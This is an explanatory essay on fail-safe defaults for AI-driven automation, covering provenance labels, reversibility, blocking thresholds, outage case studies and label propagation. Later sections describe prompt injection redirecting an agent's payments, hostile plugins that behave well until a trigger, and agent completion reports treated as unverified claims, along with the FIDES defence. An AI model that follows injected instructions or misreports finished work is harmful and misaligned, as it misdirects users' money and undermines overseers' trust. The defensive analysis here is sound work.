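# Fail-safe defaults in AI-driven automation: treating unverified components as non-deterministic and irreversible

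## What it means to assume the worst about an unverified component

An automated workflow is a series of steps that software carries out with little human attention. For example, when an invoice arrives by email, one program reads the amount, another compares it with the original order, and a payment goes out. Ordinary code once did nearly all of this work, with occasional human help. Workflows now also include language models, tools that other companies run and can change at any time, and plugins whose code nobody on the team has read. Teams have tested some of these components carefully but added others because they seemed to work when first tried.

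A fail-safe default is a setting that applies when nobody has made a decision and does little harm if nobody ever makes one. In an automated workflow, the default is to treat a component's output as unpredictable and its effects as permanent when no recorded evidence shows how it behaves. The workflow holds back every action that depends on that component until someone supplies the evidence or accepts the risk on the record.

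A component is any part of the workflow that produces a value or causes an effect, including functions, model calls, tools, plugins, data sources and the clerk who types in a date. It is verified when recorded evidence shows that a named version of it behaves as labeled. The evidence must be tied to a version because a test of last month's release is weak evidence about today's. An unpredictable language model can still be verified if someone has checked the label "unpredictable, but only writes drafts" and found it true.

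A dependent action is one that uses a component's output or assumes that the component succeeded. The assumption is easy to overlook. An email telling a customer that a refund is on its way may contain none of the payment tool's output, but it is still wrong if the payment failed. The gate is the code that decides, before an action runs, whether to allow it, block it or refer it to a person. An approval point is where the gate pauses for that person's decision. An override is a recorded decision to replace a component's default label in a stated setting.

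The combined rule appears to have no canonical source. It brings together practices that developed separately. Refusal by default comes from computer security, cautious treatment of undeclared functions comes from databases, and cautious treatment of requests that might run twice comes from web protocols. Each practice has its own track record, but those records are not evidence that the combined rule works.

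### Where a value came from, and whether an effect can be undone

The rule needs two labels. The first, provenance, records where a value came from and what kind of process produced it: fixed code, human input, model output, or unknown. Fixed code is usually deterministic, which means that it gives the same output for the same input and state. State matters because a function that looks up today's exchange rate will convert the same invoice differently on Monday and Tuesday. Deterministic code can still be wrong, as when a function uses last year's tax rate and makes the same error every time. But its test results carry over to later runs under the same conditions, whereas a language model that gives a good answer once may give a different answer next time. Provenance must also be tracked through processing, so label propagation gives each output the least trusted label among its inputs and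 its producer.

The other label is the reversibility class, which records what anyone can do about an action's effects afterwards. Reading a file has no effect that needs undoing. Overwriting a file is restorable if the workflow holds a capture, which is a saved copy of the prior state, confirmed before the action runs, that someone can use to restore the file. A mistaken card charge is compensable because a refund repairs it at a bounded cost, though the customer has still seen the charge and perhaps worried. An email to the wrong person is irreversible. When nobody knows which class applies, the rule is to treat the action as irreversible.

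Non-determinism and irreversibility need separate labels because a single "risk" score can hide which safeguard a component needs. A nightly script that deletes every file older than thirty days from a folder with no backup is predictable but irreversible. Anyone can work out in advance which files it will delete, but nobody can get them back. A language model that suggests a subject line for a newsletter still in the drafts folder may give a different suggestion on every run, but the suggestion can be ignored without consequence. A single score might well put both somewhere in the middle. But the script needs a capture of the files before it runs, which would do nothing for the subject line, and the subject line needs at most a person to read it before the newsletter goes out.

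### Why the default is refusal

The security half of the rule goes back to Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on which many people kept their files on one machine. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists five design principles that emerged during the project, the first of which is to base protection "on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access to a file by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which someone may have it. In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder repeated the argument in nearly the same words and called the principle "fail-safe defaults", the name still used. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

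Saltzer argued, in part, that the designers of a large system will give some objects inadequate thought. The default governs those objects, because everything that somebody did think about has its own setting. A forgotten file therefore stays closed if the default is to refuse access, but is open to everybody if the default is to permit it.

The rest of the argument concerns mistakes in the protection mechanism itself. If a programmer makes an error in code that grants permission, the likely result is that someone who should get in cannot and complains, so the error is found quickly. An error in code that excludes people tends to let in someone who should have stayed out. That person has no reason to report it, and nobody else's work is affected, so the error may go unnoticed for years. The two designs could therefore contain the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how long those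 mistakes go undetected.

In a workflow, the equivalent of the forgotten file is a plugin that someone added and never labelled. If a gate wrongly blocks the plugin, an invoice goes unpaid and the supplier calls about it. A plugin that is wrongly allowed to run may pay the wrong amount, and an auditor might find the error months later, or nobody might find it.

Saltzer's argument does not transfer perfectly to unattended automation. His claim that people notice a mistaken refusal quickly depends on somebody waiting for the result, as a Multics user at a terminal would have been. A workflow that runs overnight may have nobody waiting, so a blocked step can go unnoticed for as long as a wrongly permitted one. In that setting, the gate has to report its refusals for people to notice the mistaken ones quickly. Saltzer's reasoning is strong, but he offered the principle as a lesson from building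 one system and gave no count of errors under either design.

Multics broke the principle in one place, as Saltzer admitted in a footnote. Each file had an access control list naming who could use it and what they could do. An owner could write an entry that denied access to Smith, followed by a broader entry that let everyone on Smith's project read and write. The system sorted specific entries ahead of general ones and applied the first match, so Smith stayed out. The principle warns against this kind of selective exclusion, but the designers allowed it because otherwise the owner would have had to list every other member of the project by name. They knew which rule they were breaking and why, and they wrote it down, which is roughly what an override requires.

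Another principle on the same list required Multics to check every access for *current* authority. If the system stored an earlier decision to save time, its designers had to work out how to update it when authority later changed. A "verified" label is also a stored decision, and it goes out of date when the component changes.

### Fail safe, fail closed, fail open, fail silent

These terms sound alike, and people often swap them. A system fails safe if it ends in an acceptable state when something goes wrong. It fails closed if it blocks an action when a check cannot give an answer, and fails open if it permits the action. For example, if the database holding a component's label does not respond, a gate that fails closed stops the action, while one that fails open lets it through, usually because someone decided that a database fault should not halt the business.

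Failing closed is often a way of failing safe, but not always. An electronic door that stays locked during a power cut has failed closed, which is unsafe if the building is on fire. Blocking a workflow step is similarly unsafe if that step renews an expiring security certificate.

Here, to fail silent means to fail without any signal that a person or program would notice. A check that crashes, catches its own error and returns "no problems found" has failed silent. It has also failed open, and this combination is dangerous because the record then shows that the check passed.

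In dependability engineering, which studies attributes such as reliability, availability and safety and what threatens them, "fail-silent" has nearly the opposite sense and describes a desirable property. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the field's main definitions. A fail-silent computer sends nothing when it breaks, so its neighbours never act on a corrupt message. Its silence can also alert them to the fault, provided that another machine expects regular messages and raises an alarm when they stop. Engineers call the bad case an unsignalled failure, in which the service is wrong and no warning reaches the user. Because "fail-silent" in a supplier's specification could have either meaning, readers should check which one the supplier intended before treating it as a warning or a reassurance.

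### Older software that already works this way

Engineers who design web protocols and databases have long assumed the worst about unknown components, for practical reasons that predate language models.

Browsers and web servers communicate using a protocol called HTTP. If the connection drops after a client sends a request, the client cannot tell whether the server acted on it, and resending it might place the same order twice. Under the standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), whether resending is safe depends on whether the request is idempotent, meaning that it has the same intended effect whether the server receives it once or several times. PUT (replace what is stored at this address), DELETE and the read-only methods are idempotent, but POST, which hands data to the server to process in its own way, is not guaranteed to be.

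Fielding specified that a client "should not" automatically retry a request with a non-idempotent method unless it has some way to know that this particular request is in fact idempotent, or to detect that the server never applied the original. Proxies, which pass requests along, "must not" retry such requests automatically under any circumstances. As in the workflow rule, the client assumes that a repeat could do harm unless it has specific evidence otherwise.

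An idempotent operation can be irreversible, so a retry may be harmless even when the first attempt did serious damage. For example, deleting a page twice with DELETE has the same effect as deleting it once, but repeating the request doesn't restore the page.

Nottingham's draft on retries, written under the previous version of the standard, quoted a stricter rule, under which browsers and other user agents also "must not" retry such requests automatically. The present wording leaves them some room for judgement. The draft also recorded that some clients and intermediaries retried requests anyway, inconsistently and arguably against the spirit of the specification, so a default that is only written down depends on every implementer choosing to follow it.

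Web caches, which keep copies of pages to avoid fetching them again, are a smaller example. A cache must discard its copy when something may have changed the original. One browser test in Searchfox, an index of the Firefox source code, sends a request with the made-up method "FOO". If the request succeeds, the test passes only if the cache stops serving its stored copy. Because FOO's effect is unknown, the cache must act as though it changed the page. A proposal that Baker quoted on the HTTP working group's mailing list in 2011 likewise recommended that caches discard their copy after any successful method "whose safety is unknown".

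PostgreSQL, a widely used database, comes closest to the workflow rule. Before running a query, its optimizer looks for shortcuts, such as calling a function once and reusing the result. This is safe only if the function would return the same result again and has no side effects. PostgreSQL therefore lets developers declare a function IMMUTABLE, STABLE or VOLATILE, in descending order of how much the optimizer may rely on it. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a function with no declared category is VOLATILE, and a volatile function "can do anything, including modifying the database". That chapter dates from an old release, but a copy from a newer edition of the manual, begriffs open source's *Function Volatility Categories*, has the same default and adds that a volatile function can return different results on successive calls with the same arguments.

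PostgreSQL uses a single volatility label for both unpredictable output and side effects, and an undeclared function gets the pessimistic value for both. The label does not go as far as the workflow rule, because it does not distinguish changes that can be rolled back, such as a database change inside an open transaction, from changes that cannot.

A database cannot always determine a function's properties by inspecting it. *Parallel Safety*, in the copy of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by the database company Crunchy Data, explains why for a related label, which records whether a function is safe to run in a query that several processes share. Setting that label automatically would require predicting every operation the function could perform. In general, this is equivalent to the halting problem, which is unsolvable because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever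 finish. PostgreSQL does not attempt the analysis even for simple functions where it might be possible, because it would take a lot of computation and be prone to error. It assumes that every user-defined function is unsafe to run in parallel unless someone has marked it otherwise. The same limit applies to a workflow. Automatic analysis can clear some components, but no analyser can clear every safe component without also clearing some unsafe ones, so much of the evidence has to come from people and tests.

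A declaration does not guarantee how a component behaves. Yugabyte's *Alterable function-only attributes*, part of the documentation for a database built to be compatible with PostgreSQL, points out that the software cannot detect a false declaration, and that an author who gives one "is asking for wrong results". On the web, some content-editing software puts commands into ordinary links, such as an address ending in "page?do=delete". A link checker that visits every address on the site, on the assumption that fetching a page is harmless, then deletes the pages one by one. Fielding required site owners to disable such actions when a request arrives by a read-only method. Hints in the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which language models call outside tools, are also self-declared and can be false in the same way. The workflow rule therefore requires evidence about a named version,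 not just the supplier's label.

Assuming the worst can also slow things down. Crunchy Data's *Function Optimization Information* describes an undeclared function as a "black box" to the database, and queries that use it may run much less efficiently than they could. An author who declares a function IMMUTABLE gets faster queries immediately, but if the declaration is false, the wrong results appear later, perhaps for someone else. People who build workflows are similarly tempted to declare a component safe without verifying it, because treating it as unsafe stalls their work.

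## Deciding when blocking is the safer default

When the gate holds a payment, the supplier waits for its money and a clerk stops other work to look at the invoice. A simple rule is to block an action when the expected loss from running it exceeds the loss from delaying it. If p is the probability that the action goes wrong, L the loss if it does and C the loss from the delay, the gate should block when p × L > C. It should let the action run when p is below C / L.

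Suppose that holding a payment to check it costs 20 dollars, and that a payment to the wrong bank account permanently loses 50,000 dollars. Blocking is the safer default when the probability of failure is above 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or one failure in 2,500 payments. If the bank could reverse the mistake for 100 dollars, the threshold would be 20 / 100 = 0.2, or one in five. Irreversibility lowers the threshold 500-fold, even though the component and the delay are the same.

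The threshold determines how much anyone needs to know about the component. A careful person who watches a language model read a few dozen invoices can usually tell whether it gets more than one in five wrong, but not whether it fails once in 1,000 or once in 10,000. The threshold for the permanent loss lies between those last two rates. So not knowing the failure rate is usually reason enough to block a permanent action, while a short trial may clear one that is easy to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake, so a list of permissions does not help with this decision.

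The rule also assumes that the check will catch the mistake. If the clerk notices only half of the wrong accounts, blocking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 0.0008. A clerk with hundreds of approvals to review may notice even fewer. L also has to reflect how badly the loss would hurt the firm, so a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 50,000 dollars should set L higher than that.

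### How much testing would lift the block

If a component fails with a fixed probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because a component with any higher rate would produce n clean runs less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. To bring the bound down to 0.0004, a team needs about 7,500 clean runs. For the threshold of 0.2, an exact calculation gives 14 clean runs.

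Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, published in the BMJ in 1995, recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The formula applies only when there have been no failures. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/n, and the team needs nearly 12,000 runs in all.

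One can reasonably object that 7,500 clean runs is too many. The expected-cost rule calls for an estimate of p, and 3/n is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the average estimate after n clean runs would be 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.0004 after about 2,500 runs. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1,250. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can backfire in decision calculations and that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. It recommends using whatever is known about the case. That is sound advice for a component with a history, and a team that follows it should record its reasons. Very little is known about a plugin that nobody has examined, so the stricter figure is easier to defend.

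Adding up the bounds for separate components also gives an overly pessimistic bound for the whole chain. If a team tests five components 7,500 times each without a failure, the five bounds add up to 0.002, although 7,500 clean runs of the whole chain would give 0.0004. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* calls this compounded pessimism. Testing the chain end to end avoids it and also tests the connections between components.

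These numbers are reliable only if the test runs resemble real use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers that when a study reports no adverse effects, they should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The equivalent question for a workflow is whether anyone compared each output with the right answer. A test that records only whether the program crashed will count a payment to the wrong account as a success.

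The test runs must also cover the cases that matter. If only 300 of the 7,500 test invoices were in a foreign currency, the bound for foreign invoices is 3/300, or 1%, which is 25 times the threshold. Running one invoice 7,500 times through deterministic code counts as a single trial. When a supplier changes the model behind a tool, the count restarts unless someone can show that the change does not matter.

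This calculation doesn't work for a hostile component, because it has no fixed failure rate that tests could estimate. A plugin written to steal money can work correctly until a set date, or until it detects a real account number. A language model that isn't malicious has a similar weakness if strangers can write its input. An attacker who finds wording that redirects a payment can trigger on demand a failure that random testing would produce once in a million runs. Clean test runs can't rule out either attack, but it helps to limit what the component can do, for example by giving it a payment tool that can pay only accounts already on file.

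### Why waiting can beat an action that looks worthwhile

Economists have studied the value of waiting in decisions about developing wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land whose future value as wilderness was uncertain and whose development could not be undone. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be slower to develop than someone who ignores that prospect, even without an aversion to risk. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

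A two-month example, again with invented figures, shows how this works. A language model has marked an archive of customer records as no longer needed, and the workflow can delete it permanently. Deleting it now would save 600 dollars in storage fees this month and another 600 next month. There is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the company will need the records for a lawsuit next month, in which case not having them would cost the company 10,000 dollars. At the end of this month, a lawyer will know for certain whether the records will be needed.

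Deleting the archive now saves 1,200 dollars and carries an expected loss of 1,000, for an expected net gain of 200. If the company waits for the lawyer's answer, it gives up this month's 600 dollars. Nine times in ten it then deletes the archive and saves next month's 600, and otherwise it keeps the records and loses nothing. The expected gain from waiting is 540 dollars, 340 more than from deleting now.

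Both conditions matter. Without the lawyer, the company would know no more next month than it does now. Deleting the archive next month would save 600 dollars against an expected loss of 1,000, so the company would keep it. Waiting would have gained nothing, and deleting now would be better. If the storage provider could restore the archive for 100 dollars, deleting now would be worth 1,130 dollars on average, and the company should go ahead without consulting the lawyer.

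The two common measures of this benefit give different numbers. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve. In the example, this is the full 540 dollars, because waiting without the lawyer was worth nothing. Dixit and Pindyck's later measure, developed for business investment, is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. In the example, this is 340 dollars, the advantage of preserving over deleting now.

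For the same reason, the expected-cost rule compares the expected loss with the cost of delay rather than with the full benefit of acting. In the archive example, the expected loss is $1,000 and a month's delay costs $600, so the rule blocks the deletion. This comparison is fair only if the delay will settle the question and the action will still be possible afterwards.

Often, no new information will arrive while an action is blocked. If a gate holds an action for review but nobody is assigned to review it, the hold becomes a permanent refusal and the whole benefit of the action is lost. Either someone has to take on the review, or the owner should decide now on the available evidence.

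Waiting can also be irreversible. A bid held for review past its deadline is lost. The OECD notes that costs can be irreversible as well as benefits, for example when money goes into equipment with only one use. When acting and waiting both have permanent effects, irreversibility does not automatically favour blocking, so the two losses have to be compared directly.

There may also be an option between blocking an action and allowing all of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions about option value need to be modified when partial development is possible. Workflows offer many such options. For example, the company could delete one year's records, or pay a small invoice before a large one. A partial action can also produce the missing information, if somebody checks the result before the rest goes ahead.

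### When the block does the damage

The strongest objections to blocking concern protective actions, which are meant to stop harm already under way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thief is using a stolen access key and doing 2,000 dollars of damage an hour. The workflow can revoke the key, but nobody has verified the revocation tool, and a review would take an hour. The tool's worst plausible mistake is to revoke the wrong key, which would cost 500 dollars to fix. The threshold is 2,000 / 500 = 4. No probability is greater than 1, so the rule never blocks this action, even if the tool usually fails.

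Blocking can be the riskier default for shutdowns and emergency repairs, because the harm from delay often grows by the minute. Google (2026) describes an example at a data centre in the United Kingdom. The site had two main power feeds, and staff had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs. On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut off feed A. The control system should have started the diesel generators, but its sensors were on the utility's side of the open breaker, where feed B still had voltage, so it registered a healthy supply and sent no start signal. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the system blocked the transfer because of the same reading.

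The batteries could carry the load for about five minutes. They ran out before staff had moved the site to a standby supply, and customers had problems for 6 hours and 8 minutes. The control system had blocked a repair because of the same reading that had caused the emergency. Google has since changed the logic to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage. It also added manual generator starts and transfers to its emergency procedures, and staff now practise them twice a shift.

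However, a protective purpose does not justify an action unless the likely benefit of that particular action outweighs the likely harm. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, rushed to shield customers from a newly found software vulnerability by changing a security tool across its whole network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the change stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Some protective actions, such as erasing a stolen laptop, are also permanent.

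### Two outages that began in a check

Large cloud providers run checks on every request, so a check that returns no result can stop far more than one payment. On 12 June 2025, a failure in Google's Service Control blocked requests worldwide. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

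Google had added new quota code two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. None arrived during the release, so the many clean runs gave no evidence about whether that part worked. Then a policy with blank fields was inserted, the database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

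Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, a large region where servers overloaded their shared database as they restarted. On its status page, Google (2025) put the whole incident at 3 hours, with some products taking longer to clear their backlogs. The outage also took down the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, so its first notice came about an hour late.

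Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 started in a check that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions filled the check's data file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, and the software had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software crashed and visitors got error pages.

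Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, and all services were by 17:06. *Code Orange* later put the failure to deliver traffic at about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the shorter figure. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the system regenerated the file every five minutes and sometimes produced a good one.

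Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away real visitors. Letting a check continue with a made-up value is not the same as failing open, because the result depends on what the next component does with that value.

Cloudflare's own security controls also blocked some staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare check that had gone down.

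Neither crash was a deliberate refusal, but a gate designed to fail closed would have rejected the same requests, so the outages count against failing closed everywhere. In the payment example, delaying one action cost 20 dollars. When every action passes through one gate, a fault in that gate blocks them all, possibly including the action needed to repair it.

Both companies moved towards failing open, though not for everything. Google promised to separate Service Control's functions so that it "fails open" and can still serve requests when a check fails. Google did not specify whether this covers authorisation as well as quota. Failing open is much riskier for authorisation, where it may let a stranger read private files, than for quota, where it may let a customer use too much computing power.

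In 2026 Cloudflare reported that its systems now use the last known good configuration where they can, which it calls "fail stale". Where they can't, Cloudflare has chosen case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot check can't read a new file, it will keep the old one, and if it has no old file, it will let traffic through. Cloudflare also built backup routes for staff to access 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill in April 2026.

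A later Google incident suggests that not every check should fail the same way. In February 2026, a bad configuration change disabled much of the safety filtering for Google's Gemini language models, and customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google listed stricter validation of new releases and better alerts as remedies, but did not mention letting requests skip the filter. It gave no reason for this, but an unfiltered answer can do irreversible harm.

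These are the companies' own accounts, and neither estimated how much abuse gets through while a check is failing open. An attacker who can crash a fail-open check can switch it off at will. That risk may be tolerable for a bot score, but it would be reckless to accept it for a check on who may move money.

### Choosing what each action does when the evidence is missing

The gate lacks evidence when a component is unverified or when the lookup for its label has crashed. The owner of each action can use the same procedure to decide both cases in advance.

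1. Estimate the cost of holding the action for as long as a hold would really last, including a weekend with nobody on duty. Then estimate the loss if the action runs and goes wrong, using the irreversible figure when nobody knows whether a repair is possible. For a shared gate, estimate the cost of holding everything behind it at once.

2. Divide the first figure by the second to get the threshold. If it is above 1, the action should run and leave a record. If it is below 1, compare it with what testing has shown about this version of the component under conditions like the real ones. With no such evidence, assume that the failure rate is above the threshold unless the threshold is high enough for a short trial to settle the matter.

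3. Before choosing a block, name the person or test that will resolve it and the time by which the answer must come. If the action will be worthless by then, compare the loss from missing it with the loss from getting it wrong.

4. Look for a reduced mode. The workflow might use yesterday's exchange rate, save an email as a draft or pay only invoices under 100 dollars. During Cloudflare's November outage, its email service lost one source of information about senders and caught spam less accurately, but it went on delivering mail. Check what later components will do with any substitute value, because a score of zero may mean "unknown" to one program and "certainly a bot" to another.

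5. If no reduced mode is good enough, fail closed when the possible loss is permanent and the action can wait. A payment to a new bank account belongs here, as does any check on who is allowed to act. Fail open when a wrong pass is cheap to repair, a hold would stop much more than it protects, and an attacker would gain little by breaking the check.

6. List the few shutdowns, revocations and repairs that the gate must never hold, and limit each to a stated target. Give them a route that does not pass through the gate or depend on the systems they are meant to rescue, and have staff practise using it. Afterwards, find and undo any temporary workarounds, a job that Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, urged on companies that had improvised their way around the Cloudflare outage.

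7. Break the check on purpose in a test environment and see whether the action does what its owner chose. Repeat the test when the component, the check or the cost of delay changes.

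## Recording where each component's output comes from

The gate can compare a failure rate with a threshold only if it has a record of which version of which component produced the value it is checking. Most workflows keep no such record. For example, an invoice amount reaches the payment step as the number 1,240, with nothing to show whether a function copied it from a database or a language model inferred it from a blurred scan.

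### Building the record

1. List every component, including those that only supply data. Start from the code, then compare the list with a log of everything that one real run contacted. A function that looks like fixed code may call a language model or download a list from another company. People who type or choose something belong on the list too.

2. Fix the version of each. For the team's own code, record the revision. For a package from outside, record the version number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted language model, record its dated name, its prompt and its settings. For a tool that a model calls, hash the description as well, because the model decides how to use the tool by reading it.

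3. Assign a provenance label: fixed code, human input, model output or unknown. A component that mixes these gets the worst of them. A plugin that nobody has read is unknown, even though it is probably ordinary code.

4. Attach the evidence: who checked which property, on which version, under what conditions and with what result. A component's own report of success does not count. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built this rule into MATRIX, a record-keeping layer for language-model agents. In MATRIX, an agent's statement that it has finished is only a claim, and a task closes when a separate check accepts evidence that meets a written definition of done.

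5. Make the label lapse. Compute one hash over the version, the tool description and the configuration, and store it with the label. The gate recomputes it before each call. If the two differ, the label becomes unknown until somebody repeats the check.

An entry for an invoice reader might give the model's name and version date, the hash of its prompt, the label "model output" and one line of evidence: "300 printed invoices compared with the ledger on 4 September, 2 wrong amounts, no handwritten invoices tested." If someone edits the prompt on 5 September, the evidence stays on file but no longer supports the label.

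A hash covers only what the team can see. A remote tool's provider can change the program on its own server without changing the tool's name or description, and the hashes will still match. Labels for remote tools therefore also need either an expiry date or a daily check in which the workflow sends the tool a small set of known questions.

The team also has to decide what happens to values the component has already produced. If a supplier releases a new version, earlier outputs can keep their labels, because the evidence was about the version that made them. If someone discovers that the evidence was wrong, the earlier outputs lose their labels, and so does everything computed from them. MATRIX records which facts each task read, so it can find the affected work. In one test, Salas changed a policy partway through, and MATRIX used this record to repeat only 3 tasks instead of the 18 that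 a full rerun would have repeated. He wrote the test case himself, and the saving depends on a complete list of what each task read.

### How a label passes from one step to the next

Number the labels from best to worst: fixed code is 0, human input 1, model output 2 and unknown 3. If a component with label c receives inputs with labels x₁ to xₙ, its output gets the label

max(c, x₁, …, xₙ).

Computer-security researchers call this operation a join. Because it takes a maximum, a workflow can combine its inputs in any order and get the same label, and no later step can improve that label just by processing the value.

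Here is a chain of three steps that prices an order for chairs.

| Step | Producer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form saves a clerk's note asking for 40 chairs | fixed code (0) | human input (1) | human input (1) |
| A language model extracts the quantity | model output (2) | human input (1) | model output (2) |
| A function multiplies the quantity by the price in the team's own table | fixed code (0) | model output (2), fixed code (0) | model output (2) |

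The total counts as model output even though the multiplication is exact, because if the model read 40 as 400, the total would be wrong. If the price came from an unverified plugin, the total would count as unknown.

Some inputs are easy to leave out. A language model's answer may depend on anything in its context, which is all the text it received, so the answer takes the worst label in that text. The value that decides *whether* a step runs is also an input. Suppose a model marks an invoice "urgent" and fixed code then pays a fixed fee to a fixed account. Every argument of the payment comes from fixed code, but the model's label triggered the payment. Systems that track only copied and computed values miss this dependence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) prove a confidentiality guarantee for direct flows of data, but note that an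 observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

The order of the labels is a policy choice. Human input ranks above model output here because someone can ask the clerk what she meant, but text from strangers belongs under unknown, whoever typed it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a different order for language-model agents: trusted, user, untrusted, and last the output of a model that reads untrusted text. A model's output after reading a stranger's email therefore ranks below the email itself, which is reasonable because the model can add its own mistakes.

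### Why a language model is non-deterministic even at temperature zero

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness enters a language model's choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the output can still vary because the scores can vary.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many customers' requests together may group its additions differently when it is busy. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from different text.

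A team that runs its own model can force it to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually slows it down, and then test whether the same input gives the same output. Customers of a hosted model can't do this, and the provider may also change the model or the hardware. Even a perfectly repeatable model's output should be labeled "model output", because one extra comma in the input can change the answer in ways nobody can predict by reading the model.

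Costa and colleagues ran each of their agents five times on the same tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One agent completed 65% of the banking tasks on average, give or take 10.8 percentage points. An early difference can alter every later step an agent takes, so this figure overstates the variation in any single answer, but it is still a good reason to distrust the result of a single test run.

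Logging helps people diagnose past runs but not predict new ones. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a workflow engine that writes each unpredictable result to a permanent log and reads it back when someone replays the run. The replay matches the original exactly, but the next live run can still differ.

### Fixed code can be wrong, and signed code can be malicious

One objection to this ranking is that deterministic code can still be wrong, like the function with last year's tax rate, and a well-tested model may make fewer mistakes than a function somebody wrote in an afternoon. Morris and colleagues, who build deterministic workflows for clinics, concede that determinism alone does not make a result correct.

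Salas, for example, wrote a fixed rule that stopped a decision whenever a required kind of authority was missing from the file. He then tried it on synthetic case files prepared outside the setting he had written it for. On the first set, the rule ran exactly as written but did not fit the new files, so it blocked every complete file as well as every incomplete one.

The objection is right, but it doesn't count against the "fixed code" label, which only determines how much repetition and review the output needs. The evidence in step 4 has to show whether the output is true. So a gate should never allow a payment just because its amount came from fixed code.

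A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. A build attestation is a signed statement, usually from an automated build system, that identifies the source code and build steps used to produce a file. With both, a team can confirm that the file on its server was built from the code its reviewer read.

Neither a signature nor an attestation shows what the code does. If a plugin's developer adds a routine that copies customers' bank details, the build system will produce an accurate attestation for the malicious source, and the signature will be valid. A signature will also be valid if someone made it with a stolen key, or if the file is an old version with a known flaw. For a remote tool, a signature on the downloaded client doesn't cover what happens on the server. Signatures and attestations are good evidence for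 the version in step 2, but they can't replace the evidence about behaviour in step 4.

### When everything ends up unknown

Since processing never improves a label, labels tend to get worse over a long workflow, a problem known as label creep. One unlabelled plugin near the start can cause every later value to be labelled unknown. The gate then blocks everything or, more likely, somebody switches it off.

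Costa and colleagues measured this drawback in a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a language model will read. They labelled data as trusted or untrusted, and the gate refused sensitive actions once untrusted text had entered the agent's context. Their own system, FIDES, reduces label creep by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees only the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. A second model, which has no tools, can read the contents and store its answer in another variable.

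They tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Setting | Labels not enforced | Labels enforced | Labels enforced, with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

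Enforcement more than halved task completion in three of the settings, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. In Travel, FIDES instead lowered completion, because many of the tools could run on untrusted data anyway and hiding the data only made the task harder. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average advantage over plain enforcement grew from 8 to 16 points.

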